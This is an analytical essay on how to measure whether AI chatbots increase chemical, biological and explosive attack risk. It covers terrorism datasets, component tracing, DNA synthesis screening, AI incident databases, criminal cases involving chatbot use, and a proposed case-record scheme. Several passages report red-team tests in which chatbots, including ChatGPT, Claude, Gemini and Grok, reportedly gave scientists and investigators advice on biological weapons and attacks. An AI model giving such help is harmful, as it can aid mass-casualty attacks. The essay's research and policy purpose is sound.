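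The earlier years suggest that the count varies more than the formula predicts. More than ten cases occurred in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, before the public had chatbots that could give useful technical help. With an average of 6.3 cases a year, the formula predicts more than ten in about one year in 18. Benda and Doctor link the high number of jihadist cases in 2015 to Islamic State's campaign, which was near its height. The rise to 2024 also looks steeper because it started from the lowest year in the dataset. The count was still below average in 2023, the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT.

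The motives behind the cases had changed too. About 38% of the 2024 cases involved anti-institutionalist extremism, a category that includes anarchists and people who target public leaders, and racially motivated cases had also increased. Political anger could explain these changes at least as well as easier access to know-how. Three of the four cases with a defendant under 18 have occurred since 2023. This is weak evidence of an effect of AI on inexperienced people, because four cases are very few and teenagers also encounter extremists and their manuals on ordinary online platforms.

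Police activity is another explanation for the 2024 peak. The authorities stopped 80% of the plots before an attack began, so the yearly counts depend heavily on how many plotters investigators find and prosecutors charge. Delays in discovering plots can't explain the peak, because they would make the newest year look too low. The dataset covers defendants' backgrounds and affiliations and the time, place and nature of each plot, but not whether defendants used AI. The 2024 peak would therefore look the same whether chatbots had helped all 16 defendants or none.

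HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S* describes a still larger dataset, a START database with 2,976 incidents from 2023 to 2025. At nearly 1,000 incidents a year, a rise of little more than 5% would be detectable if the incidents were independent. But the reported period begins a month after ChatGPT's release, so there are no earlier years to compare it with. The total also combines terrorism with hate crimes, school violence and workplace violence, most of which require no technical knowledge, so a small effect on chemical or biological plots would be hard to detect in it.

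### Would other records give an earlier signal?

Near misses have not served as an early warning in START's data, even though a plot comes before an attack. Binder found that abandoned and interrupted plots associated with Islamic State rose one to two years after its attacks did, and later fell with the same lag. He counted 36 such plots from 2015 to 2020, or six a year, so the numbers are no easier to analyse than those for attacks. The details of these plots could still help, because if plots began to get past a technical step that once stopped them, that could be a sign of spreading know-how even while the total stayed flat.

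Criminal charges come later than plots, but they have a date and usually a supporting document. The number of charges is a poor measure of the threat, for the same reasons as in the explosives cases. The documents are more useful because a complaint or trial exhibit may include a defendant's searches and chatbot conversations. A database that recorded AI use in every case could track the share of defendants who used AI, which would depend less on the overall level of police activity than the number of charges does. That share would still rise as ordinary AI use spread, so analysts would also need to record whether the AI model gave the defendant anything that mattered to the plot.

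Poison centres, which advise the public and doctors about exposure to toxic substances, might learn of a case within hours, but most poisonings have nothing to do with weapons. If a centre received 10,000 calls a year about household and industrial chemicals, chance alone would typically move that total by about 100 either way, so ten extra malicious poisonings would not be detectable in it. A change in how staff classify calls could affect the count more than those ten cases would, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn about such changes in any routinely collected data.

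Rare substances give a clearer signal. If a region normally sees one poisoning with a particular toxin every ten years, the chance of two or more in a single year is about 0.5%, so a second case that year would justify a call to the police. But a centre that monitored 100 such substances would have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm each year. Investigators would have to find out whether each cluster was caused by an accident, a contaminated product or a crime, and what the person responsible had read or asked beforehand.

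## How are weapon components traced, and can know-how be traced the same way?

Tracing can sometimes show where attackers got what they used, which a count of attacks can't. It starts with one object and works back through the records of the people who handled it. Conflict Armament Research, an independent organisation that receives European Union and government funding, has done this in war zones since 2011. According to its *A Case For Tracing*, its investigators have documented more than 600,000 illicit weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items in 28 conflict areas. Most of this work concerns guns, ammunition and home-made bombs, but the method could apply to any weapon that contains goods somebody sold.

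### From the find to the point of diversion

Investigators start by photographing each item where it is found and recording the date and place, as the organisation explains in *Field Work*. They prefer to examine the item themselves, because pictures on social media are hard to verify and may not show the small marks that tracing depends on. They also interview the people who used the weapon and study packaging and shipping papers.

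Next they identify the maker from a serial number, a label or a lot number, which all items from one production run share. Labels can be false. Conflict Armament Research's *Upstream IED Prevention* describes two electronic parts from bomb components in Bahrain, both marked with the same manufacturer's name. The manufacturer confirmed that it had made one and identified the other as a counterfeit.

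The investigators then send the maker or a government a trace request, asking who received the item and when. The request contains the marks, the photographs and the circumstances of the find, according to a trade newsletter report, WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*. If the maker names a distributor, the investigators ask the distributor the same questions, and so on along the supply chain. They thus rebuild the chain of custody, which Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, define as a record of who controlled a material, when, and under what authorisation.

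Investigators trace an item to find the point of diversion, where it passed from a lawful holder to an unauthorised one. Goods remain at risk even after they reach the intended customer, according to a presentation, based on more than 1,000 chains of custody, in Expertise France's *Mitigating Risks of Diversion*. Governments have 28 days to object before Conflict Armament Research publishes a traced item, and anyone involved can contest the account afterwards.

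Tracing a weapon component can depend heavily on the seller's records. Between 2015 and 2017, investigators found more than a hundred drums of the same industrial product at six Islamic State production sites in Iraq. The labels led to one manufacturer in China and one distributor in Istanbul. The distributor had not recorded which batch went to which customer, so it could not match the drums to a sale. It looked through its customer list instead, and one order stood out. A new customer, whose stated business was mobile phones, had placed a large order worth about $18,000 and had never bought anything again.

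No batch number connects this buyer to the drums, so the case against the buyer is an inference from the date and oddness of the order. It is persuasive because the buyer's address also appeared on orders for parts for Islamic State's weapons programmes. Criminal trials in the United States and Spain later established that the man who organised those orders had links to the group. Conflict Armament Research does not suggest that the distributor knew any of this. The distributor says it has since begun to track sales by batch.

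Many traces never get this far. From 2015 to 2019 the organisation sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 responses (40%), some of which contained nothing useful. In 30% of attempted traces, the records no longer existed or nobody could obtain them. The weapon's age is often a problem. Under an international agreement, states should keep records of arms exports for at least 20 years, but 71% of the recovered weapons with a known date of manufacture were older than that. Successful traces therefore probably over-represent recent goods from companies and countries that keep good records and cooperate.

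### What the Islamic State studies found

Conflict Armament Research's *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* (2016) reports on a 20-month investigation in Iraq and Syria into the parts used in improvised explosive devices, or home-made bombs. Investigators examined more than 700 components and identified 51 companies in 20 countries that had made, sold or received them. They found no evidence that any of these companies had supplied Islamic State directly. Producers had sold lawfully to regional distributors, which sold to smaller businesses. These smaller businesses appeared to be the weakest point in the supply chain.

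The finding that attracted the most attention was that Islamic State had some components as little as one month after their lawful sale. However, one month is the low end of a range. One of the fastest items was sold at some point between May and November 2014, and the group was using it by early December, so the interval could have been as long as seven months. Where the report gives an exact date of sale or manufacture, the shortest interval is five to six months. Even that leaves little time for an investigation that starts after the goods have gone.

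A later and larger study, Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), analyses 1,832 weapons and 40,984 units of ammunition recovered between 2014 and 2017. The investigators traced only a portion of these items, because most loose small-calibre rounds have no lot number and requests about every item would have overwhelmed the companies and governments that had to answer them. In the fastest diversion in the study, an anti-tank weapon went from a factory in the EU to Islamic State in Iraq within two months, by way of the United States and a party to the Syrian war.

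Marks on weapons can be informative even when nobody answers a tracing request. Of the 1,832 weapons, 845 had serial numbers close to those of identical weapons in the sample. These 845 weapons formed 240 sets, each from a single production run, and the weapons in a set probably left the factory in the same or successive shipments.

Some evidence suggests that tracing reduces supply. According to Conflict Armament Research's *Stopping at Source*, Indian manufacturers of a bomb component promised tighter controls after the 2016 findings, and exports of commercial explosives from India to Lebanon fell significantly. When investigators examined the same type of component from Islamic State cells in Syria in 2022, all of it came from shipments made between 2012 and 2015, so the group seemed to be using old stock.

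This fits the view that the controls worked, but Islamic State had also lost the last of its territory in 2019, and with it much of its ability to buy and move goods. Conflict Armament Research says only that the group was either unable or unwilling to obtain newer supplies. The old stock also shows how slowly any such measure takes effect, since the group still had usable components seven years after the last of those shipments.

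### Reporting a purchase before an attack

Tracing usually starts after a group has obtained the goods. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, is meant to involve the authorities at the time of sale. It covers chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives, so it is only a model for tracking chemical and biological weapons.

The regulation bars most members of the public from buying the most sensitive of these chemicals without a licence. When a business buys them, the seller must check the customer's identity, trade and intended use of the product, and keep this information for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must also have procedures for spotting suspicious transactions involving a wider list of chemicals. A transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to suspect the buyer intends to make explosives illegally, for instance because they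 can't plausibly explain the purchase.

A seller may refuse a suspicious sale but must report it whether or not the sale goes through. The seller has 24 hours to send the report to a national contact point, with the customer's identity if possible. Businesses must also report a significant theft or disappearance within 24 hours.

The deadline for reporting a suspicious transaction starts when the seller considers it suspicious, so the system depends on what sellers notice. The Istanbul distributor sold outside the EU and had no duty under this law, but its experience shows how a seller can miss warning signs. Everything odd about the phone trader's order was visible on the day of the sale, yet the distributor singled it out only when it reviewed its sales for the investigators.

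It is hard to tell whether such reports prevent attacks. EU member states send the European Commission yearly figures on the reports they receive, but these totals rise when people are more vigilant, as do counts of interrupted plots. A more useful measure would be the share of known bomb plots in which a seller had reported a purchase before the police knew of the suspect, though even that would leave out anyone the checks had deterred.

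### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biology has a closer equivalent in DNA synthesis, where companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Many screen orders before shipping. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who is asking, and then fulfils, delays or rejects it. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that these orders are better evidence of intent than purchases of ordinary laboratory equipment, because the sequence can reveal what the customer wants to make.

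If companies also keep their orders on file, the sequence can work somewhat like a serial number. After a suspicious outbreak, investigators could compare the pathogen's genetic sequence with past orders to look for the customer. A match would be a lead rather than proof, because a natural organism can have the same published sequence that someone ordered for research.

There is no direct evidence that screening prevents attacks, because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the case for screening depends on models. The Institute for Progress cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimated that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Most of that benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the figure depends on an estimate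 of how likely they are, which cannot be checked against past incidents.

In the institute's own model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly once more than half of them take part. The institute's target is 80% of companies. Its argument relies heavily on deterrence, and it compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. This shows that partial coverage can deter people who don't know who is protected. The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because researchers could measure LoJack's effect on a very common crime, and a would-be biological attacker may be far more committed than a car thief.

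Cost is becoming less of an objection to checking customers. The institute reports a study in which AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate as a human reviewer's and cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04.

The law on DNA screening has developed unevenly. Leading DNA companies set up a voluntary screening scheme in 2009. In 2025, the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era framework and promised a stronger replacement. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a newer federal policy that applies to federally funded science and calls on Congress to cover everyone else. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 a federal screening standard will adopt a broader test of which sequences are dangerous. As of 2 October, the government had not issued the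 guidance it had promised to help companies apply the test.

A bill to cover the whole industry has been before Congress since February 2026. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would make companies screen orders and customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). The House has a narrower bill. California's Assembly Bill 1864 seeks similar duties within the state, but an opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and calls for one federal standard.

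In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined the appeal to Congress by signing an open letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Executives of DNA companies also signed, as did Richard Danzig, who led the Aum Shinrikyo study. The letter asks for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, checks on customers, and records that investigators could use to trace a threat to its source. It calls the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological risk "genuinely mixed" and says the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

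The signatories have interests of their own. AI developers were asking for rules that would cost them little, because the duties would fall mainly on DNA companies. DNA companies that already screen would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on their competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the challenges for this policy. These interests are a reason to have someone outside the industry set and audit the standard, though they don't undermine the argument for screening.

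Other governments are moving in the same direction. The Institute for Progress reports that the EU's Biotech Act contains a screening provision, that New Zealand has introduced legislation and that the United Kingdom has called mandatory screening a priority. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign companies want to sell to American customers. One German company told the institute that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers could qualify for US research grants only if their supplier screened. China has about a third of the world's DNA synthesis companies, so its decisions will matter as much as those of the United States.

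### Where the comparison with know-how breaks down

A drum of chemicals can only be in one place, so a stock check can show when it has left a warehouse, and the number on its label can connect it to a sale. Someone who copies a file leaves the original where it was, so a similar check would find nothing missing. The copy is as good as the original and has no serial number. Smith and colleagues' definition of custody, which depends on control of a material, hardly makes sense for information that thousands of people can have at once.

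Their definition of provenance, the ability to trace a record to its source and timeline, suits information better. Investigators may be able to show that a file on a suspect's laptop came from a particular website on a particular day. But this traces only the file, and the suspect may have learned the method from a textbook, a lecture or a friend. Tracing a download is therefore less conclusive than tracing a component by its batch number, which can rule out other sellers.

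Know-how is easier to trace when it leaves marks on an object. In north-east Syria, investigators compared handwritten labels on bomb switches from several districts and concluded that the same people had probably written many of them, which suggested that a few skilled individuals were making switches for the whole area. In Yemen, they found disguised roadside bombs that closely resembled devices recovered from Hezbollah. The resemblance is evidence that a design had spread, but it does not establish how, because the makers could have received training, finished devices or only pictures.

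Written instructions can have similar marks. If two manuals contain the same unusual mistake, one author probably copied the other or both used the same source. AI models make this comparison harder because they usually word an answer differently each time, so two people who learned the same thing from the same model may have instructions with no sentences in common.

It is also unclear what would count as a point of diversion. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, so people who misuse an answer were usually authorised users when they received it. Export control law comes closest to treating information like goods. Smith and colleagues note that these controls cover software and technology, and a company may need a licence to send controlled technical data abroad. But the controls generally exempt information that is already public, including much of the material AI models are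 trained on.

The nearest equivalent to a sales record is a provider's log, which connects an account to a time and to the text that the provider delivered. A log can reveal more than a sales record, because people may tell a chatbot what they want and why, while a seller often sees only an order. But receiving an answer, unlike receiving a drum, doesn't mean the user has what they need, because they may not understand the answer or be able to carry it out. Like a sales record, a log is useful only if a company made and kept it, and that doesn't happen for every AI model.

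### Could investigators link AI records to purchases?

Suppose a seller reports a suspicious order and the police arrest the customer. They find a chatbot account on the suspect's phone and obtain its records from the provider. They can then put the conversations and purchases on one timeline. If the suspect asked about a material on Monday and ordered it on Thursday, the conversation may have prompted the order. If the order came first, that conversation did not prompt it. The timeline would be better evidence of what the chatbot contributed than either record alone, but it couldn't show what the suspect would have done without the chatbot.

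Linking records in this way requires no new database. The police need legal authority to obtain each set of records, normally a court order or warrant for a particular person or account. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act governs access to customers' data at many online services. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been, even though the company already has them. A long series of chatbot conversations can be at least as revealing as a record of someone's movements, though the case was not about chatbots.

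Investigations often cross borders, which slows access to data. Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has allowed authorities in one member state to order a service provider in another to produce or preserve data. The regulation was written mainly for communication and storage services, so courts may have to decide how far it covers chatbots.

The two sets of records also have to exist at the same time. An EU seller must keep details of certain sales for 18 months, but if the AI provider deletes its logs after a month, investigators will usually have nothing to compare them with. Authorities can reduce this problem by asking the provider early to preserve its logs. US law lets them require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order. This protects evidence about an identified suspect without making companies store everyone's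 conversations for longer.

Courts would also want to know that nobody had altered a log. Smith and colleagues describe a method for protecting laboratory and trade records that could also apply to AI logs. A computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of a record and stores it with the time. If anyone later changes the record, the code no longer matches. However, a hash can't show who was typing. A seller may know a company name and a delivery address, and in the Islamic State case, investigators connected several purchases through a shared address in Turkey. An AI provider may know only an email address and a payment card.

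A more ambitious system would look for plotters nobody yet suspects by comparing the people AI companies had flagged with those whose purchases had aroused suspicion. Suppose that in a country of 10 million adults, AI companies flag 2,000 people and sellers flag 5,000. If the two lists were unrelated, chance alone would put about one person on both (2,000 × 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000), so a match would look alarming. But chemists, biologists and their students are more likely than other people to ask technical questions and to buy unusual materials. If everyone on both lists came from a group of 50,000 such people, chance would produce about 200 matches (2,000 × 5,000 ÷ 50,000), possibly with no plotters among them.

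Bulk matching would also need a much stronger legal basis than a warrant for one suspect's records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose can reuse it for an incompatible one only with the customer's consent or under a law that is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as preventing serious crime. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to retain data about practically everyone's communications, because it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary. A law that required AI companies and sellers to pool customer data would face the same objection, and conversations with an AI reveal more than the records in that case.

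It therefore matters which records investigators check first. If the police start with an order that a DNA company or chemical seller has examined and still finds suspicious, they can ask a judge for one person's conversations and explain why they need them. If they start with the conversations, they would have to search the purchases of thousands of people who have only asked questions. But starting with orders can't help them find someone who hasn't yet tried to buy anything, or who needs only everyday goods that no seller would think to report.

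## What do public records show about AI-assisted plots?

In a handful of criminal cases, investigators have compared a suspect's chatbot conversations with the rest of the evidence. Anyone counting such cases can look in court papers, press reports based on them, or public databases of AI incidents. The databases are easier to search, but they cover every kind of harm involving AI, including car crashes and wrongful arrests, and their definitions of an incident differ.

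### How the databases find and define events

The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports and public submissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The database counts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged and the AI system only implicated, a case can count if someone was arrested but not convicted, or if the AI system did not cause the harm.

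The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches the news media. The monitor defines an incident more narrowly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. It labels events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards and has a separate label for background stories. An AI system writes each entry's summary and the reasons for its label.

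The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause and by type of risk. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. A deliberate poisoning planned with a chatbot would count as human, intentional and after release. The risk categories consist of seven domains with 24 subdomains. The subdomain for weapons also covers cyberattacks, so a rise in it could have nothing to do with chemical or biological weapons. Because the tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, a rise in both sources counts as only one piece of evidence.

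If a man asks a chatbot about a poison, buys it, and is arrested before he can use it, the AI Incident Database could record a near harm, and the OECD's monitor should record a hazard because nobody was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found that safety-critical industries collect near misses systematically but that AI has no widely adopted system for this. They also list basic counting questions that remain open, such as whether the same failure counts once or every time it recurs.

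### Two entries without an attack

Two of the OECD monitor's 2026 entries concern biological weapons, and it labels both as incidents. The 29 April entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, matches a New York Times report about scientists who test chatbots for dangerous answers. La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a Spanish version of that report, states that an AI company hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a product before its release. He and other experts shared more than a dozen troubling chatbot conversations with the Times. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the companies said the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm, and that experts said an attack would still take considerable expertise.

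The experts were doing safety work, and nobody was hurt in these tests. But the monitor lists death and injury among the entry's harm types, so a search for fatal AI incidents could return it. The AI-generated explanation also mentions someone arrested for planning an attack after consulting AI, but doesn't name the person or the place. If the monitor has a separate entry for that arrest, the same case appears in two incidents.

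The 26 July entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, matches coverage of a Wall Street Journal investigation into ChatGPT users. The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING* summarises that investigation. The entry records no attack either. Its explanation counts harmful acts that users could "potentially" carry out as harm that has occurred. It also misapplies the legal category in the OECD's definition by extending it to international law on weapons of mass destruction. That category covers human rights and laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. "Hazard" would have been the better label for both entries under the monitor's rules.

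Such entries can produce a rising trend by themselves. Suppose that in one year police arrest two plotters who consulted a chatbot, and newspapers publish four investigations in which chatbots answer dangerous questions. If the monitor counts them all as incidents, it records six. The next year, police again arrest two such plotters, but newspapers publish ten investigations. The count doubles to 12 because newspapers did more testing, although no more people are plotting.

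Stories like this are becoming more common. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes a test in which federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Such tests are useful evidence about what models can do and how well their safeguards work, but a count of people plotting attacks should exclude them. It should include only cases in which someone other than a tester sought help and an authority or a court has described what they did.

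### Explosives cases in the United States

Press reports and court papers describe several cases that pass this test, but they can't show how common such cases are. The two best known are from 2025 and involved explosives.

On 1 January 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas and died. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and legal obstacles to his plan. The local sheriff called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device, according to MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*. Livelsberger's questions don't establish that he needed the answers, and because he died, no trial will test the sheriff's claim.

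The article also covers the driver who killed people in New Orleans that day, because he had worn Meta's AI-enabled glasses while planning and carrying out the attack. The two cases have little in common, since glasses that can record a street provide a different kind of help from answers about explosives. A database that tagged both attacks as "AI-enabled" would be of little use for tracking know-how.

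In May 2025 a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the main suspect, Guy Bartkus, and injuring four other people. Records from an AI chat application, which officials did not name, showed that he had researched explosives. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) states in its headline and opening that two suspects used the program, but gives details only about Bartkus. Police arrested the second suspect, Daniel Park, on suspicion of supplying chemicals for the bomb. A researcher coding the case from the headline would count one AI user too many, and one searching for "chemicals" might misclassify the bombing as a chemical attack.

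### Chemical and toxin cases

The most serious toxin case is an alleged plot in India to poison the public with ricin, a toxin from the castor plant. In November 2025, anti-terrorism police in Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad, Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, and two other men. India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and filed charges in May, alleging that the men worked for foreign handlers linked to Islamic State and that the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has yet tested these claims.

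The plot apparently got no further than production. A source close to the investigation told ThePrint that the doctor had not finished making the toxin, and soon after the arrests the police still didn't know how he planned to use it. Even if he had finished it, the toxin might have been less deadly than he hoped. According to an Indian defence institute's assessment cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, there have been more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s, and none caused mass casualties because the perpetrators generally made crude and impure material.

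AI seems to have played a minor part in the ricin plot. According to Indago's assessment (2025), the doctor followed detailed instructions from his handler and also used search engines and ChatGPT for research. The Hindustan Times account of the charges doesn't mention AI. Calling this a "ChatGPT ricin plot" would be literally accurate but misleading, because the plotter had a medical degree and a human instructor.

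In Wisconsin, prosecutors have charged Makoto Kuroda, a scientist at a university influenza institute, over the poisoning of a colleague's water bottle and shoes with laboratory chemicals. The main press source is Wisconsin Public Radio's report on the court papers, which Interia's *Naukowiec próbował otruć współpracownika. Sprawdzał dawki w ChatGPT* summarises in Polish. Kuroda reportedly admitted the poisoning and said he had resented the colleague's promotion. In the days before, he had asked ChatGPT what amounts of two chemicals would be harmful, and reportedly ignored its warnings. The colleague noticed a strange smell and taste and spat the water out.

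In 2025 police in North Carolina arrested a woman for attempted murder, alleging that she had put drugs in her husband's drink. An officer stated in an affidavit that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal drug combinations and several poisons, including ricin, according to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. In April 2026 prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. In November her husband sued OpenAI, claiming that the chatbot had helped her plan to kill him, and filed screenshots of what he says are her conversations with it.

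No court has found that she poisoned anyone. Yet the Hindustan Times published *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* when she no longer faced charges. The full headline attributes the claim to the lawsuit, but a program that reads headlines might record a second attempted poisoning. The lawsuit could also improve the evidence, because the court may order OpenAI to hand over the complete conversations, which the public has seen only in part.

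Cases that begin with a tip from an AI company can be even harder to classify. In Brazil, police detained a man in June 2026 over threats he had made in conversations with ChatGPT, and they allege he also searched for information about ricin. They found bottles of unidentified substances at his home. His lawyer says the conversations weren't serious. When the man was released in August, prosecutors had filed no formal charges, according to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT*. A similar tip led to the arrest of a 17-year-old in Lahore in November over an alleged bomb plot, but police found no explosives, according to Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen For Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026).

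None of these criminal cases involves a living pathogen. The closest public examples are five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 and that Gounder (2026) discusses in *Anthropic report*. They come from the company's own investigation, not a prosecution.

### Judging what the AI contributed

"Used ChatGPT" can describe a plotter who learned everything from a chatbot or one who checked a fact he already knew. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the person already knew, what other sources offered, whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and whether the person acted on it.

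Prior knowledge is often the easiest to establish, because employers and universities keep records. Kuroda had worked at his institute for about eight years and had published on Ebola and the virus that causes COVID-19. The court that refused the Indian doctor bail in August 2026 took his training into account, observing that a professional doctor could not have been unaware of how serious ricin is, according to Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*. But a qualification is only a rough guide to what someone knows. A doctor may know what a toxin does to a patient without knowing how to make it, so the person's training has to be compared with the particular question they asked.

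AI companies often say that the information their chatbots gave was available elsewhere. After a shooting at Florida State University, the state's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The company has an interest in saying this, though it may be right. Even if every fact is public, a chatbot may save a novice weeks of searching by choosing the relevant facts and explaining them. Relman complained that the model he tested answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, which a search engine is less likely to do.

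A fair check would compare how far the plotter got on the particular question using AI with how far someone with similar training would get in the same amount of time using only a search engine. For the Indian plot, the comparison should also include the handler, since a plotter with a patient human teacher needs a chatbot less.

Investigators don't always have the chatbot's answers, so they can't always check whether those answers were correct. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI gave the police the user's identity and messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so nobody could tell from that material whether ChatGPT had helped him, refused or tried to talk him out of it. An expert who had the replies could assess their accuracy privately and publish only the conclusion. A wrong answer could waste a plotter's time, but it could also cause harm he didn't intend, for instance by understating how dangerous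 a substance was.

Comparing the conversation with what happened next can help show whether the person acted on the answer. Kuroda reportedly asked ChatGPT about two chemicals and admitted using those two and a third. The best physical evidence in the case is the reported test of the water, which confirmed the third chemical, and he isn't known to have asked ChatGPT about that one. ChatGPT's answers may still have influenced what he did with the other two.

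An AI tool added much know-how only if the person lacked the knowledge, had no comparable source, received a correct answer and used it. The public evidence doesn't show that any case described here meets all four conditions. Kuroda's training and the Indian doctor's handler make a large contribution from AI less likely. Too little is known about the other cases to judge. The public record could easily be just as thin if a chatbot had made a decisive difference, so the cases don't show that AI has been harmless so far.

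A chatbot might also affect whether someone wants to do harm. The North Carolina lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the woman's distrust of her husband. If it did, it could have made an attack more likely without teaching her anything, so records should list encouragement separately from know-how.

### What a case record should contain

A database built to track know-how would record the answers to these questions separately, so that users could draw their own conclusions. Some of the fields could follow existing schemes. The OECD's proposed reporting framework distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor, and one classification scheme in the AI Incident Database lets coders mark a label as "known" or "potential". The table applies a possible set of fields to the Kuroda case.

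| Field | What to enter | Kuroda case |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Chemical, toxin, pathogen, explosive or none | Chemical |
| Motive | Ideological, criminal or unclear | Criminal: resentment of a colleague |
| Stage reached | Interest, information, materials, production or use | Use; the colleague spat the water out |
| Legal status | Suspected, charged, convicted, acquitted or dropped, with the date of the last check | Charged; reportedly admitted the act; outcome unknown |
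| Discovery | Victim, police, seller, AI company or other | Victim noticed a smell and taste |
| AI system | Name, and whether its provider kept logs | ChatGPT; logs not reported |
| Evidence of AI use | Full transcript, user's messages only, official statement or press claim | Police report cited in court papers |
| Subject of questions | A broad category, never the wording | Harmful doses |
| Response | Answered, refused or warned; accuracy if an expert has checked it | Warned; accuracy unknown |
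| Prior knowledge | Training and experience relevant to the question | High |
| Other sources | People, publications or searches the person used or could easily have used | Probably safety information at work |
| Acted on | Yes, partly, no or unknown | Unclear; used both chemicals he asked about, and one more |
| Encouragement | Whether the AI is said to have strengthened the motive | None reported |
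| Contribution to know-how | None, minor, substantial, decisive or unknown, with a level of confidence | Minor, low confidence |

The rating in the last row is tentative because ChatGPT's answers aren't public. A coder should raise it if a full transcript shows that ChatGPT corrected a serious mistake in Kuroda's thinking. Two people should code each case separately and publish how often they disagree, since choosing between "minor" and "substantial" requires judgment.

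Each case also needs a permanent number so that later reports update its record instead of creating a new one. The Indian plot was in the news in November 2025, May 2026 and August 2026, so a careless researcher could count it as three plots. Software might fail to match the reports because the Hindustan Times calls the doctor Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin and ThePrint calls him Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed. The record of the North Carolina case should change from "charged" to "dropped", keep both dates and omit the woman's name.

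Many fields would remain blank, as education does for most people in START's actor database, but the blanks would still be informative. If AI's contribution were unknown in 45 of 50 cases, nobody could honestly claim that AI was decisive or irrelevant, and the blanks would show which evidence to request from courts and providers.

### Newsworthy cases and a search beyond the news

All these cases became public because a journalist found them interesting, and the use of AI can be what makes a case interesting. Kuroda's case, with its ChatGPT questions and a scientist who had studied COVID-19, was reported as far away as Poland. A similar crime planned with a textbook would be less likely to get such distant coverage. News reports therefore make AI use look more common among poisoners than it is.

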